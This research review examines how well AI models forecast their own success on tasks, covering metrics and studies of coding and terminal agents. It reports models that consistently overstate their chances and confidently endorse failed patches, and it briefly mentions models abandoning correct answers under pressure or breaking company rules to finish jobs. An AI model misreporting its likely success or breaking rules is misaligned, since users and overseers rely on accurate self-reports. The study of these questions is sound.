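# What AI models' forecasts of their own performance add to their track record

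## What would it mean for a model to know more than its record shows?

A self-forecast is an AI model's estimate, given before it attempts a task, of how likely it is to succeed. Most research on self-forecasts concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models increasingly carry out work on a computer by themselves, and a self-forecast can help users decide whether to hand over a task or keep a person on it. How much users learn from the forecast depends on what they already know. Anyone can keep a model's track record, meaning its measured results on earlier tasks, and read the text of the next task. Private self-knowledge is information a model has about its own success that an outsider with both the track record and the task's text would still lack. Papers also call it privileged knowledge or privileged access.

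A user asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair a bug in a login service. Before starting, the agent puts its chance of success at 70%. According to the user's log, the agent fixed 35 of the last 100 bugs. Whether the agent's forecast should change her estimate from 35% depends on how detailed her log is and on whether other models have tried the same bug.

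### What the outsider already has

Her crudest figure is the base rate, the share of tasks of a given kind that the model gets right, which here is 35% of bugs. If the agent's forecast is 70% for nearly every bug, she should ignore it and stay at 35%. If it forecasts 70% for some bugs and 20% for others, and then fixes a larger share of the first group, she has learned something she couldn't get from the base rate. Forecasting this well is easy, because anyone who reads the bug reports can tell, without knowing anything about the agent, that correcting a misspelt variable is easier than redesigning the database.

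A more careful user sorts the log by kind and difficulty. Suppose 20 of the 100 bugs needed a change to a single file, and the agent fixed 14 of those. The other 80 ran across several files, and it fixed 21. The login bug looks like a single-file job, so her own estimate is now 14 in 20, or 70%, and the agent's forecast only repeats it. To add to this sorted record, the agent would have to predict which single-file bugs it will fail to fix. But real records are often thin. Fourteen successes in twenty fit a true rate from about 50% to about 85%, and finer sorting leaves fewer cases in each group. A self-forecast can help when there are too few cases, though it may do so by using ordinary knowledge of what makes bugs hard, which a good engineer also has.

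Other models' results on the same bug are the hardest information for the agent's forecast to improve on. If four other models have tried to fix it and failed, the user will lower their estimate well below 70% without asking the agent, because much of what makes a task hard is common to most models. This leaves limited room for self-knowledge to improve the estimate. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three language models of similar size and found that pairs of them were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. To know more than its peers' results show, the agent would have to know where its abilities differ from theirs, perhaps because its training data included the manual for an obscure software library.

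Often a user has no earlier results to consult because nobody has tried the task before. A forecast that reflects only what language models in general find hard may then save her money. But it is not evidence of the model's self-knowledge, because a different model could have made the same forecast.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. Discrimination is giving higher forecasts to tasks the model will complete than to tasks it will fail. A model that gives each of ten tasks a 30% chance of success and completes three is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its forecasts which seven will fail. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), who present *CALIBER*, a method for training models to state their confidence, warn that a model can look well calibrated by always predicting its average accuracy, even though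 such forecasts carry no information about single answers.

Three measures recur throughout the research.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model succeeded at received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

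Expected calibration error (ECE), the main metric in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), measures only calibration. To compute it, the analyst sorts the forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better.

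Here are three ways of forecasting the same ten tasks:

| Forecasts | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every task | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 60% for the three successes and one failure, 10% for the other six failures | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 90% for the three successes, 80% for the seven failures | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The mix of 60% and 10% is less well calibrated than a flat 30%, but any user would prefer the mix. The mix of 90% and 80% scores very badly on two of the measures. Its overconfidence, the average forecast minus the actual success rate, is 53 percentage points. Yet a user with a log of past forecasts and outcomes would soon notice that the model succeeds when it forecasts 90% and fails when it forecasts 80%.

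Repairing calibration takes little more than such a log. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex judged patches (proposed code changes) that it had written itself, with an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed results, cut that to 0.01. It didn't change the ranking of the patches, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, a little better than guessing. A user with a good record therefore needs the model itself mainly for discrimination. Calibration matters more to someone with no record, who has to take the model's stated probability at face value.

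Models can also rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities when they aren't forecasting their own performance. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that biological hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were no better than that of a forecaster who says 50% every time.

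Brier scores also need to be compared with a baseline. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives this baseline as *b*(1 − *b*), the expected score of someone who always states the correct base rate *b*. It is 0.25 when the model succeeds at half the tasks and 0.0475 when it succeeds at one in twenty, so a score of 0.05 may reflect skill or merely a set of tasks that the model nearly always fails.

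A high AUROC does not show that a model has private self-knowledge. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated estimator that uses only the difficulty of each question, ignores the answer, and still does well on both calibration and discrimination. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an estimator that reports only each question's chance has an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.17, and an outsider who knew the difficulties could get the same scores.

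Terminology varies between papers. Work that borrows from psychology, such as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), uses "metacognitive sensitivity" for what others call discrimination. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) use "calibration" for how well confidence ranks outcomes, so their negative findings on calibration concern what this report calls discrimination. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that AUROC mixes how well a model judges its work with how well it does the work, which makes it hard to compare models with different abilities.

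### Before and after an attempt

Kaddour and colleagues open their paper with a bug in a login service much like the one above. One agent gives a 72% chance of success before any code exists. A second, watching the work, says 78%. A third reviews the finished patch and says 92%, but the patch fails. All three run on the same underlying model, so "self" in such studies usually means the same model, not the same run. Kaddour and colleagues call this estimated chance of success the "probability that I succeed", adapting the "probability that I know" that Kadavath and colleagues measured for questions in 2022.

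The three numbers measure different things. Finlay and colleagues treat confidence before an attempt as an estimate of how often the model would get the problem right if it tried many times, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether one particular answer is right. A model that solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten should have 70% confidence beforehand and, ideally, close to 100% or 0% once it has an answer to check. After the attempt, the outsider can read the answer too, so a fair comparison has to give it to her.

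Evidence is mixed on whether a model's confidence is more accurate after it has done a task than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 1,800 questions in each domain and found that confidence after answering was modestly better on both calibration and AUROC, with the largest gains in mathematics. With coding agents, confidence before the work tended to be more accurate. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own, though all three are in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking patch raises a model's confidence, whereas a model with no patch to look at has to consider what could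 go wrong.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they reply. When asked how likely they are to solve a mathematics problem, they may therefore solve it first and report how that went, as Moran and Whiting observed. Their answer is then a judgement after an attempt rather than a forecast. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, guarded against this on short coding tasks by setting the models' reasoning allowance to zero. As a result, they tested the models in a mode that many people would not use.

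### Success and behaviour

A model can also forecast its behavior, such as whether it will abandon a correct answer when the user objects or break a company's rules to finish a job. These forecasts are closely related to forecasts of success, and papers on "self-knowledge" often discuss the two together, but an outsider predicting the model's behavior starts with different information than one predicting its success.

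*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation in a model's results was specific to that model rather than shared with other models. The figure was only about 4% for success across academic subjects, because largely the same subjects are hard for all the models. For some tests of whether agents obey a policy, it was as high as about 97%. Other models' results are therefore very useful for predicting where a model will succeed, but can be of little use for predicting how it will act. This makes a failure to forecast behaviour in one respect more damaging than a failure to forecast academic success, because there was more for the model to know about itself. The estimates depend on which models were compared. They are also upper bounds on what a model could report about itself, since it may have stable habits that it has no means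 of reporting.

### Why a model might know itself, and why it might not

The best case for private self-knowledge comes from memory for facts. Whether a model has stored a given fact depends on its own training, and its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, reflect this. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, analysed the activations of Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They found components that switch on almost only for names about which the model can recall facts, and others that switch on for names it does not recognise. These components affect the model's answers. When the researchers amplified the "unknown" component in the smallest version, the model refused nearly all questions about unfamiliar names and even declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Amplifying the "known" component could make it invent details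 about a player who does not exist. The researchers add that this self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts. Success at repairing a login service depends on a long series of steps that have not happened yet, and it is much less obvious what in the activations could represent it.

Activations also hold information available to anyone who reads the question, such as its length and subject. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports on a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, that predicted whether a model would pass each of 444 coding tasks before it had written anything. The probe's AUROC was 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, so some of what predicts success is visible without access to the activations. Tests for private self-knowledge also have to control for much subtler clues.

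One reason to doubt that a model knows more than its record shows is how it learns about itself. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn this from text about AI assistants in general, and that nothing in the usual stages of training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Most of that text must also predate the model, so it describes the model's predecessors and competitors. Such a model could give a sensible account of which tasks are hard for language models without being able to identify where it differs from them. Moran and Whiting draw that conclusion from the stated confidence of 20 models.

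Both accounts can be true of the same model if the signal exists but the stated forecast does not reflect it. There is some evidence of this. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations taken after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. The probes were better than the models' stated confidence at predicting whether the answer would be right.

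## How well do models predict their own success before they start?

Language models usually forecast more successes than they achieve. Most also forecast a higher chance of success on tasks they later complete than on tasks they fail, though the difference is often small. The evidence comes mainly from programming, where automatic tests can check whether an attempt succeeded.

### Short programming tasks

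Barkan and colleagues began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each ask for one Python function. They showed a model each task and asked for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it would solve the task in one attempt. They told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing after a prediction of success would be "a very costly mistake". The model wrote the function in a separate conversation, and the benchmark's tests determined whether it worked. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

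Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off so that the models couldn't solve a task before forecasting, and asked only for a number. We therefore don't know how well the same models would forecast if they could think about a task's difficulty without solving it.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't (an AUROC above 0.5). Among the Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with general ability. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed to have a higher AUROC too, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

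Barkan and colleagues had no human programmers to compare the models with. They instead cite work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models had similar AUROCs and ranked questions about as well as people did, or better. So a modest AUROC isn't necessarily a weakness specific to AI models.

### Larger jobs

Kaddour and colleagues studied tasks that take an agent up to about 15 minutes. They drew 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, where a typical solution alters 107 lines across four files. Besides reading the task, the forecasting agent could read the project's files and search its history, but it couldn't edit anything or run any code.

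| Model | Actual success | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | AUROC before (95% interval) | AUROC after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The overconfidence is far too large to be a sampling accident. The AUROCs are much less certain, because Claude completed only 27 tasks and Gemini only 22. The interval for GPT's pre-task AUROC runs from chance to a level that would be quite useful for ranking tasks. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank tasks by their likelihood of success.

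A user who knew only each model's average success rate could have earned better (lower) Brier scores than the models did. For GPT, forecasting 35% every time has an expected score of 0.23, while its own forecasts before the work scored 0.33. The same comparison gives 0.20 and 0.34 for Claude, and 0.17 and 0.77 for Gemini. The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for completed tasks were below 30%.

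Asking several models for a forecast didn't help. When Kaddour and colleagues counted any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, the three models' predictions before starting work matched on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models' average forecasts ranged from 64% to 99%, so most of this agreement must have been shared optimism, and a user who took it as confirmation would have been misled.

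The forecasting agent sometimes identified the right risk. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before any code was written, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the task required the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser. The agent that reviewed the finished patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

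Later in 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary compared forecasts from small and large models in *Blind Spots*. They used terminal tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, from two benchmarks, TBLite with 100 tasks and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89. Each model saw only the task's instructions and gave five estimates of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged. The model then attempted each task up to 32 times. Repeated attempts test a forecast better than a single attempt does, because a forecast of 60% can be compared with how often the model succeeds.

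All three models were overconfident on both benchmarks. The forecasts in this table are approximate, and come from adding each model's reported overconfidence to its success rate:

| Model | TBLite: success | TBLite: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B (9 billion) | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
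| Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion) | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The largest model was the least overconfident, mostly because it succeeded more often. It overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, compared with 38 and 41 for Qwen. On TBLite, the best and worst models' success rates differed by about 31 points, but their forecasts differed by only about 9. Tmax is a version of Qwen with further training for terminal work, which raised its success rate on TBLite by 13 points but slightly lowered its forecasts.

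In this small sample, the models judged the difficulty of the tasks better than their own ability. Every model lowered its forecasts on the harder benchmark, by only two or three points less than its success rate fell. But on one task, in which an agent had to set up authentication for a web connection, Qwen and GLM both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

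Even GLM's Brier score on TBLite, 0.21, was no better than the 0.20 it would have scored by forecasting its average success rate for every task. Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROCs, so their results show less about how well each model could identify the tasks it would fail.

### Deciding which tasks to accept

A forecast matters most when a model or its user can decline the task. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct function earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation, and the researchers prompted the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They also turned reasoning off in this experiment, because a model that had already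 solved the task before deciding would take no risk by accepting.

The researchers chose 271 tasks that every model in their original group had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Filling nine places with either a solvable or an unsolvable task gives 2⁹, or 512, possible sequences, and they ran each model through all of them. For two later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they replaced a few tasks so that the same pattern held. Half of the contracts were solvable. Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, and declining every contract also earns nothing, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract.

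This design leaves out every task that some models in the original group could solve and others could not. A model can therefore forecast its own success well by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. This was mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, since their AUROCs hardly rose. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, which is the right share, although its AUROC hadn't improved. GPT-4.1 became slightly better at ranking the contracts but kept accepting nearly as many, and its profit stayed around zero.

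A model's profit can rise even if its forecasts get no better at separating solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Average profit per contract, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts the model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. A model that accepts every contract has 100% for both, so it earns nothing. If it instead accepts only the contracts with its highest forecasts, and these include 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns an average of 20 cents per contract. Its AUROC stays the same because its forecasts haven't changed; it has only stopped accepting the contracts it ranked lowest.

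Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its forecasts did. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, which they measured from the models' choices. For each amount of money *w* that a model had earned so far, they found the forecast *p* above which it tended to accept. At that threshold the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

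where *u* is the value that the model's choices imply for each level of earnings. A model interested only in average profit would have a threshold of 50%. A risk-averse one wants better odds, and all the models were risk-averse. Since their forecasts were also too high, the caution cancelled part of the overconfidence.

The thresholds predicted nearly all of the models' decisions, which is some evidence that the stated forecasts are related to the models' choices, so their accuracy matters. But experience didn't correct the forecasts. After eight contracts, half of them unsolvable on average, every model still forecast success on more than half of the next ones. Some smaller models became worse at ranking contracts as the conversation went on, and Claude Opus 4 did worse overall than all the Sonnet models.

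Asking models about something other than their confidence may also improve these decisions. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate several things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task required and their ability to do it. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Effort worked best on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on recalling facts. Using the best rating for each model gave an AUROC about 7 to 10 percentage points higher, on average, than using confidence. This overstates the benefit a little, because picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results can never do worse than using confidence alone.

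Those ratings came after the answers, so they are not forecasts. For a test before the attempt, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models decline hard questions, after telling them to reflect first on confidence, effort, ability or all three. The results varied a lot between models:

| Share of attempted questions answered correctly | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
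| Must answer everything | 28.2% | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| May decline, no reflection | 32.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% |
| Reflects on confidence | 35.2% | 45.7% | 52.8% |
| Reflects on effort | 39.4% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Reflects on all three | 41.5% | 53.4% | 53.2% |

Declining questions at random would leave these percentages unchanged, so Claude and DeepSeek must have been able to predict, at least partly, which questions they would get wrong. Thinking about effort may not have improved those predictions, because a model can also raise its accuracy on the questions it still attempts by becoming more cautious, without predicting any better, just as the Sonnet models raised their profits.

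The researchers' second measure, F1, combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its would-be errors that it declined. Claude's F1 was 0.49 when it reflected on confidence and 0.59 when it reflected on effort. The increase is inconclusive, because Claude gets 72% of the questions wrong and would have scored 0.84 by declining all of them.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks. When they controlled for an outside rating of each task's difficulty, they found that the effort ratings models gave after answering still helped predict failure. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the ratings reflect more than the wording of the question. However, an outside rating of difficulty is a weaker comparison than other models' actual results.

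### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected models that began with a poor forecast to correct it as they worked. Their third experiment tested this with 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in open-source software. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a short program. After each call it stated the chance that it would eventually succeed, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. Four of the ten models ran with reasoning on, because a model can't use hidden reasoning alone to complete a task that requires looking through files and editing them. The earliest forecast came after one tool call, so it was slightly better informed than one based only on the task's text.

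Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, then fell below its starting point as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Most OpenAI models ranked tasks better as they worked. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC for their final estimate than for their first. The models with reasoning on did no better than the others, and some did worse.

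Kaddour and colleagues instead found that confidence fell as a job progressed. They showed the record of an unfinished job to a separate agent running the same model, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell on both successful and failed jobs, and Claude's fell further on the successful ones, by 46 percentage points against 38. The average forecast therefore moved closer to the actual success rate, but the drop in confidence didn't distinguish failed jobs from successful ones.

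The two studies differ in their models, their tasks and who makes the forecast. An agent in the middle of a repair may see each step as progress, while a reviewer looking at an unfinished repair may mainly notice what is missing, though neither study tests this explanation directly. Both studies found that Claude models ranked tasks less well late in the work than early on.

Models were also optimistic about each other's finished patches. On a sample of 25 patches, GPT gave its own an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that favouritism towards one's own work can't explain the overconfidence.

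Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although the sample is too small to be sure the difference is real. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good patches as for bad ones. A user could get the same effect more easily by correcting the forecasts afterwards.

### Predicting scores and running times

Success is often a matter of degree, so an agent can forecast a score instead of a probability. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that designs algorithms for finding recurring patterns in DNA. Before writing any code, the agent had to record a hypothesis and a predicted range for the new algorithm's score. In the next round, it had to compare that range with the result. Smith made these steps compulsory because an agent told only to follow the scientific method would skip the prediction or write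 its hypothesis afterwards. In one example, the agent expected a change to raise the score on one protein's binding sites by 0.01 to 0.02, but the score fell by 0.03.

Such forecasts were difficult because improvements were rare. In the main search, 17 of about 64 evaluated versions beat the previous best, so an agent that always predicted an improvement would have been wrong nearly three-quarters of the time.

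Smith also tested whether this predicting and checking led to better algorithms than a much simpler method, which is to draw many separate programs from the same model and keep the best. Seven of ten versions of the agent's loop failed to beat the simpler method. The full procedure did worse than the simpler method while using seven to eight times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. This is evidence about the value of forecasting to the agent itself, but a forecast could still be useful to someone deciding whether to pay for the next round.

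An agent's forecast of its running time can be checked against its actual running time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. In separate runs, they let the agents work without a time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
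|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

The typical error is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low, so an error of 2.6 times on a ten-minute job means a forecast of either 26 minutes or just under four. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, but these agents overestimated it.

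The agents could still distinguish long jobs from short ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the equation log *T̂* = *α* + *β* log *T*, where *T̂* is the forecast time and *T* the actual time. If forecasts grow in proportion to actual times, *β* is 1. It was 0.89 for both Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. Sol consistently overestimated by a factor of about three, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove much of its error. Fable and Astra overestimated by factors of only 1.3 and 1.4 on average, so most of their error varied from task to task and no single correction could remove it.

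The agents weren't simply repeating how long the jobs would take a person. In a smaller study, Sol and an earlier version of Fable gave estimates three to four times longer when asked how long a skilled human professional would take. When users asked Astra to work for a set period, it typically missed by a factor of only 1.18, but it could check a clock as it worked, so this doesn't show that it can predict how long a job will take.

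### Underestimating general ability

Models' overestimates of running time already suggest that "overconfident" is too simple a description of their self-assessments. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), a blog post of 5 December labelled "quick experimental results", challenges that description more directly. Variengien asked recent models to estimate their position on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability. Their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, from its line of small, cheap models, gave similar estimates.

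The models also knew their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version. Chat services normally supply this information in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation, and Variengien left that out. Ordinary users may therefore see less of the problem.

Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test their own abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes they did make came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a model released after that date. The models in the contract experiment were also slow to revise their forecasts after failing, but they had only a handful of outcomes that the researchers showed them, while Variengien's models could choose their own tests.

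Like Blandfort and Pawar, Variengien suspects that a model's estimate of its own abilities comes largely from text about earlier AI systems. Millions of practice tasks during training make the model more capable, but it seems to keep no usable memory of how well it did on them. Such a model would underestimate its abilities whenever progress had been fast.

A model can underrate its general ability and still be overconfident about single tasks. To forecast success on a task, it has to judge both its own ability and the task's difficulty. An agent might rate itself no better than last year's models and still forecast a 70% chance of success because it hasn't noticed a complication that will make its patch fail. The results on terminal tasks suggest another possibility, that a model's forecasts stay around 80% whatever its real ability. Such a model would look overconfident on tasks where it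 succeeds 40% of the time and underconfident on tasks where it succeeds 95% of the time. If forecasts stayed at that level as models improved, overconfidence could turn into underconfidence.

The estimates may also be low because the highest scores on Epoch AI's index in a model's training data belong to older models. A model could have a fair idea of what it can do, not know what score that corresponds to, and name a number that is too low. Asking the same models for both their place on the index and forecasts on a common set of tasks would help separate these explanations. Until someone does that, a quick experiment on one scale is weak evidence that recent models have stopped being overconfident about the tasks they are given.

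## How well can outsiders predict a model's success from past results?

Outsiders with good records of a model's past results can predict its success fairly well when those results cover varied tasks and the new tasks resemble them. They do worse on unfamiliar tasks, and often they can't tell which questions within a single benchmark a model will get wrong. Their usual tool is an assessor, a predictor trained on past results to forecast how another system will do on a task. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) distinguishes assessors from verifiers, which check an answer after the system has produced it. An assessor forecasts the result before the attempt, without running the system, so it is a natural alternative to a self-forecast.

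### Building an assessor

The user with a log of 100 bugs could build a small assessor herself. She needs the result for each bug, because an average of 35% doesn't show which ones the agent fixed. Each row of her data holds a task, the system that attempted it and the score. If she has tried several agents, she can train one assessor on all their results.

She then turns each bug report into numbers, called features. She could count the words in the report and the files it mentions, or she could use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists.

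Next she fits a predictor to the rows. A simple choice is logistic regression, which calculates the chance of success *p* from the features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

The software finds the weights *b* that best fit the recorded results. If the agent tends to fail more often on bugs that span more files, the weight on the number of files will be negative. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found, on twenty prediction problems, that training an assessor on a related measure of error and converting its forecasts afterwards sometimes works better than training it on the exact measure of interest.

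Finally, she tests the assessor on bugs she didn't use to fit it, since a flexible predictor can memorise 100 cases without learning anything general. A harder test uses bugs from a different project. The assessor may have learned that the model tends to fail on bugs whose reports mention "payments", a pattern that might not hold in the second project.

### Predicting answers within one benchmark

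Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (*PredictaBoard*, 2025) followed these steps for 41 language models. They used each model's results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 11,383 difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and set some questions aside for testing. They combined four ways of turning a question into features with three kinds of predictor, which gave 12 assessors per model and 492 model-assessor pairs in total. The assessors used only the text of the question, not the model's answer or activations.

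Most pairs had an AUROC close to chance, and a few came near 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues also used Winkler's score, a version of the Brier score that gives 0 to a forecaster who always states the model's average accuracy and 1 to a perfect forecaster. The best pairs reached about 0.15. For most of these models, then, thousands of past results did little to help an outsider who already knew the model's average accuracy.

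Assessors achieved a high AUROC only for accurate models. For the weaker models, assessors with richer features did worse than those with crude ones, probably because they fit noise in the training questions.

One of the best pairs combined a version of GPT-4o with an assessor, a logistic regression that predicted from a question's text whether GPT-4o would answer correctly. The questions the assessor most confidently but wrongly expected GPT-4o to get right were short, and many looked straightforward. Those it wrongly expected GPT-4o to fail were very long, and many concerned law or engineering. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these errors to GPT-4o rather than the assessor, because the assessor's estimates were reasonable given the text. If GPT-4o could have detected in advance that it was likely to get those short questions wrong, its own forecasts could have added a lot to the assessor's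 predictions.

To find out how many questions she can safely hand over to a model, a user can rank them by the assessor's forecast and accept as many from the top as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs let her accept a large share, but that isn't hard when the best model gets 75% of all questions right. The share fell sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for every assessor at limits below 5%.

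The researchers then tested the same assessors, still trained only on MMLU-Pro, on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 5,761 questions chosen because earlier language models did badly on them. The forecasts were worse, especially in calibration. The best pairs also differed from those on MMLU-Pro, so performance on familiar questions was a poor guide to which assessor to trust on new ones. The test left out GPT-4o because Pacchiardi and colleagues had no BIG-Bench Hard results for it.

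People also find such predictions difficult. In an online challenge set by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, people did only marginally better than random guessing at predicting where GPT-4 would succeed.

### Rating what a task demands

Embeddings mostly capture a question's topic, which may have little to do with why it is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses difficulty ratings instead. Its 18 scales run from 0 to "5 or above" and cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and volume of work. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale means that about a tenth as many people could meet the demand. A 19th rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

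GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five of the researchers. Fifteen models then answered all the questions.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by their level on that scale, leaving out any question that demands more on another scale. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level. In its basic form the curve is

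*p*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))),

where *d* is the level of demand, *k* sets how steeply success falls and *a* is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. The abilities on all 18 scales make up a model's ability profile.

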